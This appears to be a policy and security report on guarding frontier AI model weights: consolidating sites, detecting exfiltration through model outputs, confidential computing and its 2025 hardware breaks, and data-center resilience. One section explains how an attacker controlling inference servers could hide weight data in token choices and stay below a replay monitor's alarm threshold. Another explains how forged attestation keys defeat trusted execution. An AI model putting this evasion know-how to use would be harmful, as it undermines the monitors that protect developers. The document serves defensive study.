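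A developer that splits 1,389 replicas among ten sites has ten perimeters to protect instead of one. The number of perimeters therefore matters more than the number of replicas, since even a single rack in a foreign city needs its own guards, alarms and trusted technicians.

### How the answers could carry the weights

If hackers take control of the machines that run a model, they can use the public service to send out pieces of the weights in place of answers. At a million tokens per second and four bytes per token, the service sends out 4 megabytes per second, enough to carry the example model's 1.6 terabytes in 4.6 days. A thief who needs only a tenth of the file, the safety margin that RAND suggests, would have that much in 11 hours.

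An outbound limit cannot be lower than the legitimate traffic, so it can do little to slow a theft here. A cap that makes a theft take one year allows 51 kilobytes per second, about an eightieth of what this service needs. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding public services from the SL5 Network. RAND likewise does not recommend its secure inference data centers for general use.

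The developer could divide the service into ten separate enclaves, each with a tenth of the traffic. A thief inside one enclave would then need 46 days to get the whole model. This division doesn't require more sites, because all ten enclaves could be on one campus, where they would not need ten sets of fences and guards. The developer could also give each of the 139 racks its own outbound limit. One rack sends out about 29 kilobytes per second, so a thief who controlled only that rack would need 21 months.

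These times apply only if the thief is confined to one enclave. A software flaw shared by all the enclaves would cut the time back to 4.6 days. The racks would also need separate networks and control systems, which would make it harder for the operator to move work between them.

A gateway at the edge of the site can slow the thief further by sending each answer only to the customer who asked for it. The thief would then have to pose as a customer. If the thief's accounts received 1% of the traffic, copying the example model would take about 15 months instead of 4.6 days. A limit on each account would help, although a state could open thousands of accounts. The gateway has to be separate from the machines that run the model, or a thief who controlled those machines could change its rules.

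### Checking the answers

Monitoring can reduce how much data a thief can hide in answers that look normal. A model gives each possible next token a score, and software then uses random numbers to choose among the likely tokens. Someone who controls the machine can instead choose tokens that encode a hidden message, while the text still reads well.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes fixing the seed, the starting value of the random numbers. A separate, trusted machine can then replay a request and see which token the model should have chosen at each point. The two machines sometimes disagree because chips round numbers slightly differently, but mostly when the two best tokens are almost tied. A mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is much more suspicious.

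On a model with 30 billion weights, their detector reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that a thief who uses 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day to steal a one-terabyte model would need more than 200 days instead of about one. For the example service, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from 4.6 days to two and a half years.

In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the method on four models with a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. The rule missed every attack in which the thief did not know the seed and raised false alarms on almost all normal traffic. The earlier study had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this rule was one possible way to use its classifier.

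Their own monitor adds up weak evidence across answers. They set it so that the chance of a false alarm would be at most 1%, however long it ran, provided that the traffic stayed similar to the normal answers used for calibration. The monitor detected every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically after six to 14 answers. But a thief who knew the seed could hide about 0.03 bits per token in the answers of one 30-billion-weight model without setting off an alarm within 250 answers, by changing tokens only where two candidates were nearly tied.

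The table applies these results to a service that sends out a million tokens per second, all of which the thief can read.

| Capacity available to the thief | Rate | Time to take 1.6 terabytes | Time to take 160 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outgoing data | 4 megabytes per second | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| Reduced 200-fold, as estimated by Rinberg and colleagues | 20 kilobytes per second | 2.5 years | 3 months |
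| 0.0304 bits per token, undetected in the follow-up tests | 3.8 kilobytes per second | 13 years | 16 months |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the models in both studies had at most 32 billion weights, a fiftieth of the example model's 1.6 trillion. The follow-up tests stopped after 250 answers, and the monitor might detect the same attack in a longer test. However, even a leak of 0.0304 bits per token can carry a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, in about 8,400 tokens.

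The trusted machine needs a complete copy of the weights, so the developer has to put it inside a protected boundary too. A replay is faster than the original request because the machine can process a finished answer all at once instead of producing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues put the speedup at three to ten times. Checking every answer would therefore take roughly 10–33% more computing power, while checking one in a hundred would take well under 1% more. An alarm helps only if somebody can shut down the service or the affected machines before the thief has taken enough of the weights.

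### Fewer places for the strongest model

A developer can run its strongest model at a few well-protected sites and weaker ones at many ordinary sites. Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's own network this way, with lower-risk models running outside the Weight Enclaves. In a public service, software could send easy questions to a small model nearby and only difficult ones to the strongest model. If the strongest model handled a tenth of the million tokens per second, its site would send out 400 kilobytes per second, and a thief would need 46 days to copy the model. Dividing all the traffic among ten enclaves would also give 46 days, but the developer would have to protect ten boundaries instead of one.

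The division works only if the weaker model is much less valuable to a thief. Developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so a small model may have many of the same abilities. Competition also makes the division hard to maintain, because customers who pay for the best model will not want to wait for capacity at its few sites.

Restricted release reduces the number of users instead. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, an opinion article from 2026, discusses US curbs on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those working as researchers at American laboratories. Such rules do not limit how many sites may hold a model, but they could make consolidation easier, because a service without foreign customers has less traffic and no need for sites abroad. However, the developer loses sales, and US laboratories that depend on foreign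 researchers become less able to work on their own models.

A developer could also wait before sending a new model abroad. OpenAI offers only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna under its UAE inference guarantee. It does not say why, and the reason could just as easily be a chip shortage, an export rule or low demand as security.

Whatever OpenAI's reason, a delay reduces what a thief can gain at the foreign site. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, a rival could match a year-old model with about 35% of the computing power it originally required. The stolen model might still be dangerous in the hands of someone who could not afford even that much. Delay also does not protect the newest model at home, which remains the most attractive target.

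### Hosting models in the Gulf

The UAE is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE company G42 is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The cluster's first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. If it has as many chips per megawatt as the first building at Abilene, 200 megawatts could support about 97,000 chips, enough for 1,350 replicas of the example model.

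The Gulf's main commercial attraction is speed. According to The National, state-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a solar and battery project to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. But Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's existing data centers, so most of the supply is still to come.

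Local computing power also helps a developer win customers. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC to use AI in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A state company may care more about having a secure supply of computing power and keeping its data in the country than about delay. The delay would be short even without a site in the Gulf. Frankfurt, for example, is about 5,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds.

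Building in the Gulf also has a strategic argument in its favor: it gives the United States influence there. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips and other technology. If US companies stayed away, Gulf states might turn to Chinese suppliers and the United States would lose this influence. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, recommends that the government continue to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards that keep both countries from overtaking the US in computing power. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, also favor global partnerships, but they also want companies and politicians to rebuild trust in AI at home.

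One argument against hosting sensitive weights there is that G42 controls the building, and its controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE could have good reason to protect the site, since it would lose a valuable partnership if weights were stolen. But it also controls the police, the courts and the border, so a developer would have little chance of keeping the state out if it decided to enter. Brookings notes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate.

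A host country could also use the data center as leverage in a dispute, because a developer cannot easily move a gigawatt of equipment. Physical attack is another danger. Reuters' sources said the UAE began to reconsider its single campus after the Iranian strikes of March 2026 and would probably build a network of smaller sites instead, though G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Using more sites could limit the damage from an attack, but each site with the weights would need its own protection against theft.

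Brookings argues that policymakers should decide which assets and workloads can go to which countries, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites as a whole. It regards facilities that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research, as especially exposed. A model that is already widely available, or soon to be replaced, would be a much smaller loss. Brookings plans to rank countries and workloads in later papers.

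### Sharing a building

A developer that needs only a small site in a country can rent space in a colocation data center, where several companies keep their own servers and share power, cooling and network connections. More than 90% of public data centers work this way, though they have only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026).

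Shah and Feldman warn that an American company's servers could be one rack away from those of a Chinese company, which must obey China's intelligence laws. A neighbor could hide a listening device nearby, or a contractor who replaces broken parts could install altered ones. Attackers could also get in through flaws in shared cooling and management systems. Shah and Feldman describe what a capable spy could do, but they do not describe a case in which anyone stole weights this way, so we can't tell from their argument how often it happens.

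Renting can let a developer open a regional service much sooner than building, because the landlord may already have power, permits and network connections. A landlord could also build one highly secure facility and divide the cost among several tenants. But a spy who got into that building would be close to several developers' models at once.

The risk also depends on how much of the building the developer controls. RAND's SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, so a locked cage in a hall shared with other tenants would not qualify. A developer that rents a whole building avoids sharing it with other tenants, but the landlord may still own the cooling and power systems and employ the people who repair them. Chips that let the developer verify remotely what software they are running might make some rented sites safer.

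For now, developers have to set most of the conditions themselves. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead. They add that landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are. So before sending weights to a shared building, a developer would need a contract that lets it see the tenant list, vet the maintenance staff and remove its equipment if an unacceptable neighbor moves in.

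## Can encryption and secure hardware replace consolidation?

Secure hardware can keep a cloud company's administrators and many hackers away from a model's weights, but it does not yet stop a state with physical access to the machines. If only approved chips could read the weights, it would matter much less who owned the buildings or how many there were. Chipmakers and the large cloud companies already sell a version of this, called confidential computing, and RAND's benchmark includes it at SL4. In 2025, researchers defeated it with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Users have since begun to check where each machine is and who guards it, so site security matters again.

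### How confidential computing works

A developer can easily encrypt weights in storage or on their way between buildings. But a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine can then normally read them from its memory. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe how confidential computing closes this gap. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot look into. The process has five steps:

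1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that identifies it. This key is the hardware root of trust, and everything else depends on nobody being able to copy it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and stores the fingerprints where later software cannot change them. This is a measured start-up.
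3. The developer, who may be on another continent, sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains the fingerprints and the number, which rules out an old report. This exchange is called attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If everything matches, it releases the key to the weights in a form that only this environment can open.
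5. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model. The processor encrypts what it writes to ordinary memory, keeps other software out of the AI chip's memory, and encrypts data that travels between the two.

Attestation identifies the running software but does not show that it is free of flaws. If an approved program has a bug that lets a customer read its memory, the chip will still report the program as approved.

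### What companies offer now

A cloud company divides its machines among customers with a program called a hypervisor. On a machine with Nvidia's H100 chip, the hypervisor can normally read both the main memory and the AI chip's memory, but confidential mode blocks its access to both, as ACM Queue explains. This would stop an administrator with Edward Snowden's privileges from simply copying the weights, so the feature is useful even in a developer's own buildings.

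According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips support this mode without changes to customers' code. The example model needs at least nine chips, so the protection also has to cover the links between them. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends this protection to a whole rack. The slowdown is apparently small. In NVIDIA's own tests on Blackwell, models ran at 98% of their normal speed in the best case.

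Amazon, Intel and AMD also offer trusted execution environments. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use confidential computing for models that serve customers. But manufacturers share no common format for attestation, developers have to manage very large numbers of keys, and security staff investigating an incident cannot look inside the environment. Most of this work also concerns serving, although the weights are equally sensitive during training.

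### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, three groups of attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, exploited the connection between a server's processor and its memory. For each, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. This required opening the server but not the processor.

The attacks exploited a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can learn which result stands for which data without finding the encryption key. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this weakness, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manufacturers accepted weaker encryption to raise that limit to a terabyte.

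| Attack | Equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An interposer that only listens, on the older DDR4 type of memory | Intel's SGX, including the keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | An interposer costing less than 50 euros that redirects memory addresses, on DDR4 | SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP; on SGX, the researchers could read and write protected memory |
| TEE.fail | A listening setup costing less than $1,000, on the newer DDR5 memory | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP |

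The price of the Battering RAM device comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. Earlier work put the cost of a setup like TEE.fail's at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Even RAND's lowest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could afford the equipment, so the main obstacles are skill and physical access to the hardware.

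TEE.fail's most serious result for model weights was extracting an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for unprotected machines and pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. If a developer's key server accepts any genuine, updated Intel machine, a thief could buy one, extract its attestation key, forge a report and receive the key to the weights without entering a data center.

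The researchers did not read weights directly from an Nvidia chip. An AI chip's fast memory sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot where someone could insert a board. Reading that memory directly would probably take much more skill and better equipment, but a thief who can forge the attestation does not need to do so.

### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both answered that their products were not meant to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The two earlier attacks involved the third generation. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations.

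Software cannot fix the underlying weakness because the encryption is built into the processor. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix it, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said the same of its current chips. Intel's newer processors offer an integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, but it does not stop an attacker from observing memory traffic, which is all that TEE.fail requires.

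The manufacturers' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud service, where the customer trusts the cloud company to guard the building. Confidential computing protects that customer from a rogue administrator or another customer. But it is poorly suited to a developer that wants to put weights in a building whose owner it does not trust, because the owner has the physical access that the manufacturers don't claim to protect against.

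AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 against an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack is outside the company's threat model and describes the updates as an extra layer of defense.

### Attacks that need no hardware

Guarding the machines does not stop every serious attack. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that used only software and required no interposer. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then extracted the secret the chip uses to derive its signing keys. The five steps above depend on that secret, and a thief with it can make an insecure machine appear fully updated. Milan is an older generation, so a developer can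 refuse to send weights to it, but the attack shows that a chip's root of trust can fail without physical tampering.

Hostile software can also watch a protected machine from outside without breaking the encryption. A set of tools called TDXRay traces which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses and when. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says that it had already documented the behavior these techniques exploit and excluded it from its own protection. AMD recommends that programmers write software whose timing and memory use do not depend on secret data. Such traces are more likely to reveal a user's text, or the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, than the weights themselves.

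Nobody outside Nvidia can easily judge how many flaws remain in its system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out how its parts fit together before they could test whether data stays protected between the processor and the AI chip. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

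### Checking who guards the machine

Nobody can repair existing processors, so some users now ask where a machine is as well as what software it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that the organization guarding a machine vouch for it by signing a certificate for its processor's unique identification number. The developer then checks that the number in the attestation report matches one on a certificate.

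This extra check would stop a thief who extracts an attestation key at home, because the key is tied to the processor it came from and no trusted organization has signed a certificate for that processor. In tests on rented cloud machines, it took about five milliseconds. Sakurai works for a company that sells confidential computing, but the test software is public.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes. Intel's lets the owner of any Intel machine vouch for it, while AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. A third approach relies on a separate security chip in the server, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond and could have its own flaws.

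All these schemes assume that the organization keeps intruders away from its machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach them, whether through poor management or a tampered delivery. A developer that trusts three cloud companies' certificates for machines at thirty sites therefore still needs all thirty sites to be secure. The certificates identify which company is responsible for guarding each machine, but they do not improve security at the site.

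### What the draft SL5 standard still finds missing

Thiergart and colleagues require secure chips inside every Weight Enclave in addition to the walls, guards and outbound limit, and developers may not drop any of those measures in exchange. The chips must also meet stricter requirements than those that manufacturers sell.

In the draft, the AI chip has to protect itself from the host, the ordinary processor that runs the server. The AI chip controls which memory the host can read, and the host cannot override this even with full administrator privileges. Data arrives encrypted, and the AI chip blocks the host's access before decrypting it. Chips verify one another before exchanging data, encrypt all links between them, and run only signed code. They also need protection against physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data when it detects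 an intrusion.

Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's trusted execution environment, the same kind of environment that TEE.fail defeated. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that commercial manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but an OC5 operation can be expected to use them.

The remaining gap is that programs that are harmless separately can leak data in combination. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, might close this gap because it doesn't require the developer to trust the host. Firmware on the AI chip checks that operations run in an approved order, so a compromised host cannot reorder them to copy the weights. Alternatively, a developer could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require the manufacturer's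 help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either method is practical for training and research.

Timing is also a problem because hardware security features take years to develop, and manufacturers have to include them before finalizing a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time for the 2028–2029 target.

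### Secure weight modules

A flaw in any of dozens of components in a general-purpose server can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the server with a secure weight module, a sealed device like those RAND described for SL5 in 2024. No such module exists yet for a frontier model.

The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and its chip would lack the general-purpose instructions that someone could use to copy data. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and the fixed pathways connecting it to the working area could not carry weights out. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations. Because the device is simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work.

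Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop a casing that resists the most capable states, and expect the complete module to take several years. Someone also has to control the keys. The manufacturer usually controls them on today's chips, which a developer or government might not accept for a module meant to resist states.

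Modules could make it safer to serve a model from many sites, but they would not help a developer train one at several campuses, because write-once memory rules out ordinary training. They also would not protect against distillation.

Even with good modules, the number a thief could reach would matter. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of opening a stolen module before it erases itself. If the state can steal 100 modules, its chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Spreading modules over many lightly guarded buildings gives a patient attacker more attempts, so the developer would still need to notice quickly when one went missing.

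### Splitting a model between sites

A different approach is to split the model so that no site has all of it. The simplest way is pipeline parallelism between sites, with a quarter of the layers at each of four sites. A thief at one site then gets only 400 gigabytes of the example model.

The slowdown depends on the distance between sites. If the sites form a ring with 1,000 kilometers of fiber between neighbors, each token spends at least 20 milliseconds in transit. A model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would slow to 25. The chips can process other requests while a token is in transit, but each user still waits twice as long for an answer.

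Traffic between sites is a bigger problem. Suppose the intermediate results for each token are 16,000 numbers of two bytes each. At a million tokens per second, each site would send 32 gigabytes per second to the next. A site's entire share of the weights could leave in 12.5 seconds at that rate, so an outbound limit would be useless. A thief also might not need all four parts, because someone who recorded the inputs and outputs of the missing layers could train replacements for them.

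Secret sharing hides the weights better. To conceal a weight of 7, a developer could give one site the random number 52 and another site 55. They add up to 107, and dropping the hundred leaves 7. Someone who stole only one of the numbers would learn nothing about the weight. Each site stores a file only as large as the original, so a developer could use this method for backups. But to run the model without reassembling the weights, the sites have to exchange messages during almost every layer. In 2023 a research system, PUMA, which divides the work among three computers, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. That is 15,000 times slower than 50 tokens per second, and the example model is about 230 times as large. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly with encrypted numbers, avoids these exchanges but requires so much computation that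 it is also impractical for such a model.

Any such scheme fails if the sites collude or the same thief gets into all of them. If each of four sites has an independent 2% risk of theft each year, the chance of losing all four parts in the same year is negligible. But if three-quarters of each site's risk comes from a flaw that all the sites share, splitting doesn't reduce that portion, and the total risk is still about 1.5% a year, compared with 3.5% if each site had a full copy. To prevent collusion, the developer would also need the sites to have owners and governments that are unlikely to cooperate with one another, and any one of them could stop the model by withholding its part.

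### Which attackers the tools stop

The table covers a rented site where the developer controls neither the building nor its staff. The last column applies only if someone succeeds in building a secure weight module as designed.

| Attacker | Confidential computing now | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Usually stops them | Stops them |
| An administrator, or a hacker who controls the operator's software | Usually stops them, unless the chip or the approved software has a flaw | Stops them |
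| A technician who can open a server unobserved | Does not reliably stop them | Probably stops them |
| The building's owner or the host government | Does not stop them | Delays them and may stop them |
| A supplier who alters the chip or copies its secret keys | Does not stop them | Does not stop them |
| A customer who trains an imitation on the answers | Does not stop them | Does not stop them |

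Confidential computing is therefore most useful against attackers up to OC3 and against OC4 operations that work only over a network. It makes a well-guarded cloud region much safer for a valuable model, because far fewer of the cloud company's employees can reach the weights. If the developer also accepts only machines on a fixed list, a key stolen elsewhere is useless.

An OC5 operation can bribe a technician, tamper with a delivery or enlist the host government. Against such an attacker, encryption that fails once someone opens the server adds little protection at a site the developer cannot guard. For models that need SL5, today's secure chips belong inside a few guarded sites, where they limit what an insider or intruder can read.

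## What does consolidation cost in resilience?

Consolidation hardly affects a developer's ability to keep a copy of its model, because a backup fits on one drive and can be stored in any vault. But consolidation makes the developer depend much more on each campus for computing capacity. The developer can reload lost weights within hours, but it needs years to replace a lost gigawatt of chips, buildings and power equipment.

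### Backup copies

To resume training, the developer needs the chips' working data as well as the weights. For the example model, the two total 20.8 terabytes by the earlier estimate, which would fill 11 two-terabyte drives. If a courier takes a full set of drives to a distant vault once a week, losing the campus sets training back about a week, or 7% of a 100-day run.

A backup is one more thing to steal, but it is easier to protect than a replica in use. Nobody needs to read it until an emergency, so it can stay encrypted and offline. The developer still has to guard the key, which is short enough to split into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. Suppose each share has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss each year, independently of the others. The yearly chance that a thief gets at least two shares is about 0.03%, and so is the chance that the developer loses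 at least two. With three complete copies instead, the chance of losing all of them would be one in a million, but the chance of theft would be about 3%.

Backups also help after sabotage. If someone secretly alters the weights, the developer can restore an older version, provided the saboteur could not reach that one too.

### The price of spare capacity

Suppose that a developer divides its work equally among n sites and wants to carry on at full capacity after losing any one of them. The other n − 1 sites must be able to do all the work, so each site needs 1/(n − 1) of the total. The n sites together then have n/(n − 1) of the capacity the developer needs, and the spare part is:

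n/(n − 1) − 1 = 1/(n − 1)

Two sites therefore need 100% spare capacity, four need 33% and ten need 11%. To survive losing k of its n sites at once, the developer needs spare capacity of k/(n − k). If k is two, that is 100% with four sites and 25% with ten.

Gerber gives the industry's claimed cost as $59 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a developer that needs one gigawatt and splits it between two equal sites would spend an extra $59 billion on enough spare capacity to still have the full gigawatt if it lost either site. The extra cost would be about $20 billion with four sites and $6.6 billion with ten.

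Few companies would buy that much idle equipment as insurance. Gerber's revenue figures imply that losing a gigawatt for two years would cost $30 billion to $60 billion in sales. If each site has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss over five years is $3 billion to $6 billion, however many equal sites share the work. The spare capacity is therefore hard to justify by lost sales alone when there are fewer than about ten sites. The case is stronger for a developer that fears it could never regain its position after an attack. That concern was Thiergart's reason for adding availability to the goals of SL5.

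Spare capacity can be used for work that can wait, such as experiments or early training runs. If a quarter of the work across four equal sites can wait, the developer can stop that work when it loses a site and keep everything else running. With two equal sites, half of the work would have to be able to wait. The surviving sites also need the weights for any work they take over. A developer following the draft SL5 standard would have to store those weights there in advance or send them on a drive.

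### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

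Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of one another, and Amazon designs the region to withstand the loss of one zone. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April. By the formula above, a region with three zones would need 200% spare capacity to survive the loss of two.

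In September, Amazon said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its UAE zones. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Most customers had moved out by April, on Amazon's advice. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes an Amazon statement that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

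The damaged capacity has taken much longer to recover. More than six months after the strikes, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon had restored five in each country. The UAE, which normally strictly controls domestic companies' data, let some organizations move theirs abroad in the meantime.

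Amazon's customers could move to other regions because the company has 39 around the world. A developer that keeps its strongest model at three campuses has at most two left if it loses one, and could not quickly rent replacements that meet SL5. Even ordinary capacity may be hard to find. The head of a company that resells Amazon's services told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

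AI campuses are also larger than the buildings Iran hit, and harder to hide. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of what they said was the site. Reuters later confirmed the location with two people familiar with the project. The guards, fences and alarms that keep intruders out don't protect against drones, and neither does the shielding that the draft SL5 standard requires.

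### The fire in Daejeon

An accident can do as much damage as an attack. South Korea's National Information Resources Service ran hundreds of government computer systems in a data center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out there while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries and burned for nearly 22 hours. It directly damaged 96 systems in one server room, but the government had to restore 709 in total. Specialists had to take equipment apart, clean out the dust and test it.

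A week after the fire, 110 of the 647 systems then known to be affected were working again. Full restoration took 95 days, until December 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The outage disrupted services including postal deliveries, digital identity cards and crematorium bookings.

Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* describes the permanent loss of 858 terabytes from an internal storage service with 125,000 users. That is enough space for more than 500 copies of the example model. The government had not backed up the service because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Officials believed that final reports had survived in a separate document system. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 4.3% of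 the servers in Daejeon had a disaster recovery system, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did.

The fire is a better argument for backups than against consolidation. An AI developer could avoid a loss like the storage service's for the price of a few drives. The 95-day recovery is harder to avoid, because the government had to repair or replace the machines. The fire also stopped far more systems than it burned, so a developer cannot assume that a fire in one hall of a campus will leave the others running.

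According to a Korean-language Yonhap report from October 2026, South Korea's government will first copy the data of 121 Daejeon systems to a center in Gongju by mid-2027, then add the servers needed to run those systems there by 2028. Yonhap's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* adds that 76 top-priority systems will have backups running at separate data centers, so that staff can restore service within an hour.

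A senior official warned that two centers cannot run the same system live if they are too far apart, because they have to share every change in real time. Distance matters less for serving an AI model, since the weights stay the same between requests. Two campuses on different continents could hold identical copies without exchanging anything, and switching between them would interrupt only the requests in progress.

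### When separate sites fail together

Adding sites helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. On July 10, 2024, a faulty 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia disturbed the voltage six times in 82 seconds. Data centers in the area switched to backup power, and demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts at once. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that data centers accounted for the entire drop.

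This endangered the grid but did not in itself interrupt computing, since backup power exists for such moments. When demand suddenly falls, frequency and voltage rise, and according to NS Energy, operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power plants but not of customers on this scale.

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, recorded another drop in demand of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM lost 3,800 megawatts of demand on July 22, 2026, its largest such event. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. One of its officials said the data centers were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early.

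The operators are cautious because switching to batteries costs them almost nothing, while a voltage dip that shuts down a rack can be expensive. They also copied standard designs from one campus to the next, and POWER, a trade magazine, argues that this is why the campuses disconnect together. Ten sites with the same protective settings on the same grid may therefore respond to a fault as one. If a grid outage outlasts their generators' fuel, all ten will stop.

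The behavior of these sites is also hard to predict. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that grid planners' models could not predict how 77% of the data center load NERC assessed would respond to a disturbance. In November, NERC and PJM sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals on reliability requirements for computational loads, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. Consolidation would not remove this problem, because the disconnection of a single gigawatt campus would be nearly as large an event as the one in 2024.

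Sites that share no power grid can still depend on the same software. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon disrupted much of the internet for about 15 hours, and a separate failure at Microsoft disrupted the websites of companies such as Costco and Starbucks, according to Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*. Amazon traced its failure to an automated system that had deleted the network address of a database service in Virginia. Microsoft blamed a faulty configuration change in the network that directs traffic to its services. Neither failure damaged a building, but both affected far more users than the drone strikes, whose effects AP described as local and limited.

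An AI developer could create a similar weakness by making every site depend on one key server to release weights to approved chips. If that server failed, none of the sites could restart a model.

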